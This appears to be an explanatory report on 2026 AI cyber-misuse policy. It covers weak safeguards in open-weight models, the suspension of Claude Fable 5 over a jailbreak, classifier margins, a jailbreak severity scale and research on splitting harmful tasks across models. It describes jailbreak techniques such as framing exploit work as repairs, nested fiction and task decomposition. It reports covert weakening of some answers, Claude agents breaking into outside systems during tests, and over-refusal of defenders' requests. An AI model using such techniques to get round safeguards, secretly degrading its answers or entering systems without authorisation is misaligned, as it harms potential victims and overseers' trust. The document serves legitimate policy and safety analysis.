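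CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on users admitting to bad intentions. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models did.

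For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but used the US models through hosted services, with any outer classifiers their developers had set up. This comparison is realistic about what an attacker would face, but it does not show whether GLM-5.2 had weaker safety training or merely lacked the classifiers. CAISI also warns that its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, because people who run it themselves can remove its refusals.

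Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) is less reassuring about GLM-5.2. It cites security consultant Jason Baker, who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. They may have had better jailbreaks than CAISI's public ones, or described their work in neutral terms, which CAISI's exploit tests suggest would often have been enough.

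Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that these controls included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights themselves, so people who run their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

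CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

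Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights. Anthropic's comparison combines the effects of Claude's training with those of the safeguards around it. The high figures for GLM-5.3 do not show that Z.ai's safety training got worse after GLM-5.2, because Anthropic and CAISI used different tests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Weak safeguards matter more when the model is capable. In July 2026, UK AISI found that leading open models trailed leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. Its earlier tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

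The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

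The range fits the best open model better than open models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders in cyber ability.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a small number of simulated networks. These networks also had no defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, UK AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

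Refusals barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. The open models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could do about 71 with V4-Pro, although extra attempts would not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

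The gap gives defenders some time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which could build complete exploits by itself, to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They describe GLM-5.3, released about four months after Mythos Preview, as another model with strong abilities of this kind. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time but could not stop another company from publishing a similar model.

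GLM-5.3 may still be some way behind leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but leading models did better.

### The case for openness

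Open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. UK AISI points out that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Park et al. and Pan et al., for example, needed to examine a model's internal calculations to study how refusals work inside it.

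Cost is another reason people use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading systems. The committee considers them a security risk and says much of their use is hard to track. But it complains that the US has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance, and recommends building one. It therefore objects more to dependence on China than to open weights.

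Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies shouldn't control access to them. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since its staff turned to GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help them analyse a break-in. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

### Marginal risk

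Another argument for openness is that we should judge a released model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. For example, the attacker in the Talos logs who switched to an "uncensored" model would have gained little from the release of another one.

In CAISI's tests, how much GLM-5.2 appeared to add to attackers' abilities depended on which model it was compared with. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that was already available, scored an estimated 32%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 gave attackers about 7 percentage points more than they could already download. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%, but CAISI tested it with its outer safeguards turned off, and ordinary attackers cannot use it that way, so its higher score does not show that GLM-5.2 added nothing. The fair comparison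 is with what attackers can actually get, including access to hosted models through stolen keys or false claims of permission.

Early tests of another Chinese model also suggest that some warnings were exaggerated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August 2026 that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The US and British centres had tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 exploit tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in about 20 on average. This is good evidence about Kimi K3, but Brockman was responding to the later launch of GLM-5.3.

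Measuring only marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each raises the share of attempted tasks that attackers complete by 7 percentage points. Together they add 35 points, but a developer who compares each new model only with the latest open one would measure an increase of just 7 each time.

Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model's weights have been released. Microsoft can cancel keys if it finds that it has let the wrong people into its service. If Z.ai finds that a model gives attackers more help than it expected, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

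## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 after the US government restricted them because of a reported jailbreak. Customers could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders use such models to repair important software. It released Fable 5 to the public the same day, with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. A serious enough bypass of those safeguards could therefore give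 anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its vetted partners.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. Its researchers tested Fable just after the launch and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports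 that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has said little publicly, except that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Accounts of the next day, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. telling it to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

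The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison, who had set up a script to test his access every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

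The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users. The company might have kept serving them if it had been able to check users' nationality, so the lack of this access control made the shutdown much wider.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

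### What the bypass produced

Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic is not paying her.

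By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the work as ordinary repairs. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

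Her description of test scripts sounds more innocent than Anthropic's description of exploit code, but both may refer to the same thing. A good test of a security fix often tries the attack to see whether it still works. The same script can show an attacker how to break into an unpatched system.

Anthropic's first statement described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without a bypass. It did not mention exploit code. On 30 June, the company acknowledged the code and reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws in its tests. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

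These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous that wasn't already available, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have got with the same technique. Known and planted flaws are useful for checking whether a safeguard fails, but they may be too easy to find to show what the model can do without the safeguard. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Testing the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find would have been more informative.

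### Why the government acted

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave its side publicly. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026).

An official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic because it did not see other models as national security threats, since they were less capable than Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's point about weaker models. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, whereas the official was concerned about what the model behind the safeguards could do. If a simple request got past the safeguards, a better one might produce more harmful output.

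A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The criticism is more about the company's conduct than the severity of the jailbreak.

The jailbreak alone does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked many of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. Officials were already worried about who could use it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close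 to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Others suspected political motives. The administration and Anthropic had been in a dispute for months over military uses of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, and called its legal basis "very shaky".

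The available evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon found. The government has not published a technical case, and Moussouris's account largely agrees with Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

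### How the safety margin works

Anthropic divides security work into four categories and trains Fable's classifiers to distinguish between them:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until better controls can identify legitimate users |
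| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs or malicious software | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. It includes much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models, so that a disguised harmful request would have to look clearly safe to get through.

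In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a large margin, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 8,000 harmless ones. The larger margin therefore blocks 875 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. That may be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could help shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

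The safety margin also affects how serious a successful bypass is. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would normally block, but only from the safety margin or the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help. Anthropic considers the known Fable jailbreaks, including Amazon's, to be minor.

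A wide margin disallows more harmless output, so it produces more jailbreaks of the least serious kind. A headline about someone jailbreaking Fable could refer to a student getting help with a textbook exercise. But a company can also be too quick to call a jailbreak minor, because its own view of what is harmful determines whether a request falls in the margin.

It is also unclear how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. On 12 June, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Fable's own documentation describes a jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal,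 though it seems more serious than Amazon's result.

### Monitoring and data retention

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop everything, so it also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and analysed patterns of use afterwards. For Fable, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and improve its defences.

The retained data helps Anthropic investigate attacks that were not recognisable when they happened. If a researcher reports a new technique, Anthropic can search the previous month's traffic to see whether others have used it. A company that deletes conversations immediately could block future attempts but might never find out what earlier attackers obtained. The policy also means that Anthropic holds confidential code and documents for longer, and the company acknowledges that the policy has hurt it with customers.

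### The repair and its side effects

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier will handle variations or new attacks.

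When the classifier blocked a request, the system told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code. The classifier therefore did little to keep those results from an attacker. It is more useful against someone who tries the technique on harder targets, where Fable might succeed and Opus might not.

Anthropic blocked the technique, but the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The increase in blocked harmless requests supports her second claim. In July, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that software flaws remain even if a model's safeguards make them harder to find.

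*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports similar complaints from users, some of whom found basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted. Many users thought Fable's safeguards already blocked too much, while the government had criticised them for letting too much through, so one classifier threshold could not satisfy both.

Anthropic was also criticised for safeguards that users could not see. At launch, it had Fable give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Users who didn't know an answer had been weakened could end up relying on bad work, when a visible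 refusal would have let them switch to another tool.

### Narrower biology safeguards

Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the company had not yet built a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. It chose to release the model with a crude block instead of delaying it for weeks or months.

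On 7 August, Anthropic replaced that block with a narrower one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now ask about symptoms and lab results, but Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

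Unlike lowering the threshold, training a classifier to better distinguish harmful from harmless requests can let it allow more harmless ones and still catch most of the harmful ones. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how many harmful requests it misses. The 85% therefore measures convenience, and the effect on safety is uncertain.

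### Vetted access

Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Vetting users gives the company that information before they make a request.

Project Glasswing began in April with 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and then added about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic later started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, so an approved researcher can ask questions that Fable would block if an anonymous user asked them.

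Vetting can fail too. An approved organisation may have a dishonest employee or have its login details stolen, as happened to Microsoft's customers. A developer and a government may also disagree about whom to trust, as they did over Mythos's partner list. One might see a Korean company as a useful defender and the other as a security risk. Small companies and independent researchers may find it harder to get approval than large companies.

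OpenAI also restricted early access to its new models, though at the government's insistence. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of the GPT-5.6 family's capabilities before the wider release in July. A preview lets officials look for problems before release, but it does not identify who uses the model afterwards.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

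The dispute was hard to settle partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable's return, it published a fuller draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

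The first criterion is capability gain, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The second is breadth, the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which it works. The third is ease of weaponisation, how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The fourth is discoverability, how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

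Reviewers score each criterion, add the scores and convert the total into a level. They can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, for example because the jailbreak has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0, however easy or widely known the jailbreak is.

Anthropic has not published a score for Amazon's finding, but the available facts suggest how one might look:

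| Criterion | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code | Zero |
| Breadth | Worked on several flaws, but only for finding them and, once, demonstrating an exploit | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | Simple requests, but several manual steps afterwards | Middling |
| Discoverability | Confidential at first, then widely described in the press | Low at first, then high |

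The zero for capability gain in the first row ends the calculation, so the result is CJS-0. If a reviewer gave one point for capability gain, the other three criteria would also count, and the simplicity of the technique could raise the level noticeably. The result therefore depends far more on the reviewer's judgement of capability gain than on any other judgement.

That judgement depends on whether the reviewer is scoring Amazon's actual results or the technique itself. Zero seems right for the results, which appear to have given an attacker nothing new. But the published tests do not show whether the technique could make Fable find flaws that no other model can. The draft says that such an ability would be dangerous, so the technique could deserve a higher score.

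A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. IT Brief New Zealand describes two other examples from the draft. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless example from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

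Other scales use different criteria. CNAS also proposes four, but one is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. Anthropic's scale doesn't score this separately, although an agent that works for hours can do more damage than a single answer. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats a technique as more serious if it works on more companies' models. Anthropic's scale can rate such a technique as less serious, because unlocking an ability in one model adds little if ten unprotected models already provide it. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding how urgently one of them must act.

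Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what AI companies could learn from CVSS, a widely used severity score in software security. A shared score for jailbreaks could have helped in June by requiring each side to say which criterion it disagreed about. It could not have resolved a disagreement about Mythos's foreign partners or about whether Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

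Anthropic also has a stake in the final scale. Its draft would probably give the lowest rating to the finding that led to its best model being taken offline. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models across the industry and assess their severity. That would make the scores more independent if the agencies published enough of their reasoning for others to check.

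### Later claims and unanswered reports

People continued to report bypasses, but some claims were weaker than they first seemed. On the morning of 12 June, before the export order, OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) summarised Anthropic's reply to one such claim. Anthropic said the technique got past the model's conversational refusals but left the separate classifiers working. If so, the attacker defeated only one layer of the deployment.

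When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It said it was creating a team to monitor important reports around the clock, and promised to begin work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

A complaint in December suggests reports of other jailbreaks did not always get such attention. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who had worked with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University and found seven ways to jailbreak language models. Claude was vulnerable to two. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of them, called Inception, and says exactly the same prompts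 still worked. The researcher also says Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) independently documents part of this story. It describes Inception, a jailbreak that uses nested fictional scenarios and affected eight companies' services, including Claude. CERT notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and had received no statement from it by 29 April, when CERT last updated the note. Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had not provided one either, and DeepSeek was the only listed company that had.

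The note shows that the jailbreak existed and that Anthropic knew about it more than a year and a half before the December complaint. It does not show that Inception still works or that the company ignored later emails. An old prompt may also start working again after a company replaces its model, so "resolved" could have been true when Anthropic wrote it. Testing old jailbreaks on each new model would catch this.

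CERT rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for more serious purposes. According to the December report, the researcher's seven techniques produced recipes for drugs and petrol bombs and advice on enriching uranium. Much of this may be easy to find elsewhere, so the jailbreaks might add little to what an attacker could already do. But a company that doesn't notice when an old, published jailbreak starts working again may also miss a more dangerous one.

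The complaint also links the jailbreak to cases in which Claude agents entered outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. During security tests, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. Nothing in that description suggests that anyone had used Inception, so the link looks weak.

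An earlier complaint, reported by ClawdBytes (2026) in May, came from a researcher who said that Anthropic's address for reporting model flaws sent no reply in 94 days. The researcher said the only two responses they received were standard messages that treated the findings as feedback. The site is obscure and gives only the researcher's side. Still, two complaints about unanswered reports are a reason to ask Anthropic how many reports it receives and how quickly it replies.

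By comparison, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the export order, while its best model was offline and the government was waiting for a fix. Fable's greater abilities may justify some of the difference. But the new reporting channel covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so someone who finds that another Claude model gives out drug recipes still has to use the older channels.

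## The argument that safety is not a property of the model

Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much broader version of that claim in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that for most kinds of misuse, we cannot meaningfully ask whether a model is safe until we specify where and how people will use it. If they are right, safety training has limits even if it stops every jailbreak.

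### The argument and its main example

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually has no way of knowing what that will be.
3. An attacker can keep it that way by leaving out whatever would give the plan away.
4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, where a fraudster's message tricks someone into opening a malicious file or web page. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. The model writes it, and the fraudster attaches a malicious file. An honest manager might ask for the same email and attach a timetable. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives.

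Adjusting the model would not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people ask for such a reminder, ten of them are fraudsters, and all the requests read alike. A model that refuses half of the requests stops five fraudsters and turns away 4,995 honest users. If it refuses one in ten, it stops one fraudster and turns away 999 honest users. Because the requests read alike, the ratio is the same at every refusal rate.

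The recipient's email scanner has more information, since it can examine the attachment and check where any links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have improved over a couple of decades, and that they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news stories accurately, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false posts did.

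### Exceptions and recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument to misuse and say it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents and prompt injection. They also make two exceptions within misuse: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of how it is used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception too, but withdrew it after a reader objected that consent also depends on context. A model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. They still think this blanket refusal is worthwhile, because users lose far less from it than they would if models refused to write emails.

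This correction exposes a gap in the argument. The model lacks the context in both cases, yet refusing is sensible for nude images and absurd for emails. The conclusion that defences belong mainly outside the model therefore depends both on the context the model has and on how much harmless use a refusal would block.

The first two of the essay's four recommendations are to put defences where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners do, and to judge a model by its marginal risk. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor considered the marginal risk of open models substantial for non-consensual intimate images but low for finding software flaws. Their judgement about software flaws predates models such as GLM-5.3.

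Their third recommendation is to use red teaming as an early warning. They think asking whether someone can misuse a model is pointless, since "the answer is always yes", and would rather learn what new things attackers can do with it. For example, they wanted warning if models could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. The following year, Anthropic caught a group that had used Claude for most of the practical work in an espionage campaign.

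Finally, they want outsiders to lead this testing, because developers have a reason to avoid it. A developer whose model gives a dangerous answer can correct it and avoid bad publicity. But a developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may find that the system works and that it can't stop others from building one. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly selling a model people could use for attacks.

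Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Someone reviewing an account can consider hundreds of requests together, and perhaps an attack that has already happened, while the model must judge each request as it arrives.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with a post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property" in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. He found some of the essay's points important and others incorrect. In his view, some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thought that finding the best place for each takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful.

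The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor said explicitly that red teaming and training models to refuse are not useless, and O'Keefe accepted that many safeguards belong outside the model. The main difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume a defence against misuse belongs outside the model unless there is a special reason to put it inside, while O'Keefe would decide each case on its merits.

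Later work on GPT-5 partly supports O'Keefe. OpenAI trained the model to produce "safe completions", which help the user as far as the safety rules allow. In OpenAI's own tests, this made the model both safer on dual-use requests and more helpful. Both can improve because a model can vary how much detail it gives. A general explanation of a biological process may satisfy a student but be of little use to someone who needs working instructions, so the model does not have to know which of them is asking. The method would not help with the reminder email, because the fraudster and the manager need the same text.

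### Three requests

The argument holds to different degrees for different requests:

| Request | Does the harm depend on context? | What the model may not know | Where safeguards can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder email | Yes | What the sender will attach | Email scanners, account monitoring |
| Sexual images of children | No | Nothing that would make the request acceptable | Training data, refusals, checks on finished images |
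| A search for flaws in software | Yes | Who owns the software, and whether the user will repair the flaws or exploit them | Vetting, limits on exploit code, monitoring, faster repairs |

All four steps hold for the email if the attacker is careful, but many attackers are not. The bulk mailer in the Talos logs, for example, gave the model enough information about the plan to trigger an objection. Better training might have prevented the model from then complying, but it could not stop a fraudster who asked only for a reminder.

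The argument's first step fails for sexual images of children, because no purpose makes the output acceptable. The developer can train the model to refuse every such request without turning away legitimate users. The model may still misjudge someone's age or be jailbroken, so checking the finished image is also useful.

The search for software flaws falls between these cases. A list of flaws can be used to repair a program or to break into it. The model can read the code but usually cannot verify a user's claim to have permission, and guessing from the user's vocabulary works badly. Scale Labs' research on defensive refusals, which Campbell and colleagues also describe, found that a model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defender's request if it contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". The model refused none of the requests to analyse logs, which contain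 few such words.

Vetting can supply the missing information about who is asking, but some security requests can be judged without it. For example, Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block ransomware for everyone, so the developer can build that rule into the model or its filters and use vetting and monitoring for the ambiguous searches.

The software example also shows that "outside the model" is too vague. A classifier that reads only the conversation is outside the model, but it has no more information than the model about who owns the code. Anthropic's classifiers are good at recognising disguised requests, which is a different problem from missing context. A safeguard can make up for missing context only if it has information that the conversation lacks, such as a verified identity, the account's history or the file attached to an email.

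### Tasks divided among safe models

An attacker can also hide the context by splitting a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with pairs of fairly safe models. One was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other complied but was usually too weak to do the job well. The capable model did the difficult but harmless work, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part.

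One experiment tested whether models could produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. On 300 such tasks, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Dividing the task and giving every part to the same model brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from combining the two models. Another experiment tested whether models could make realistic nude images of people in unusual settings. Neither image model succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but the pair succeeded 30% of the time.

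Nobody jailbroke the capable models, which produced only output their developers allowed. Perfect safety training would not have prevented these results, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts. The exact rates are less certain, because GPT-4 judged the software and Claude wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts to jailbreak the capable models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than using a second model.

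Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared the two approaches directly. They wrote dangerous biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The table shows how often an attacker got the right answer from three of the models they tested:

| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided into harmless-looking questions |
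|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 45–51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 42–46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 79–82% |

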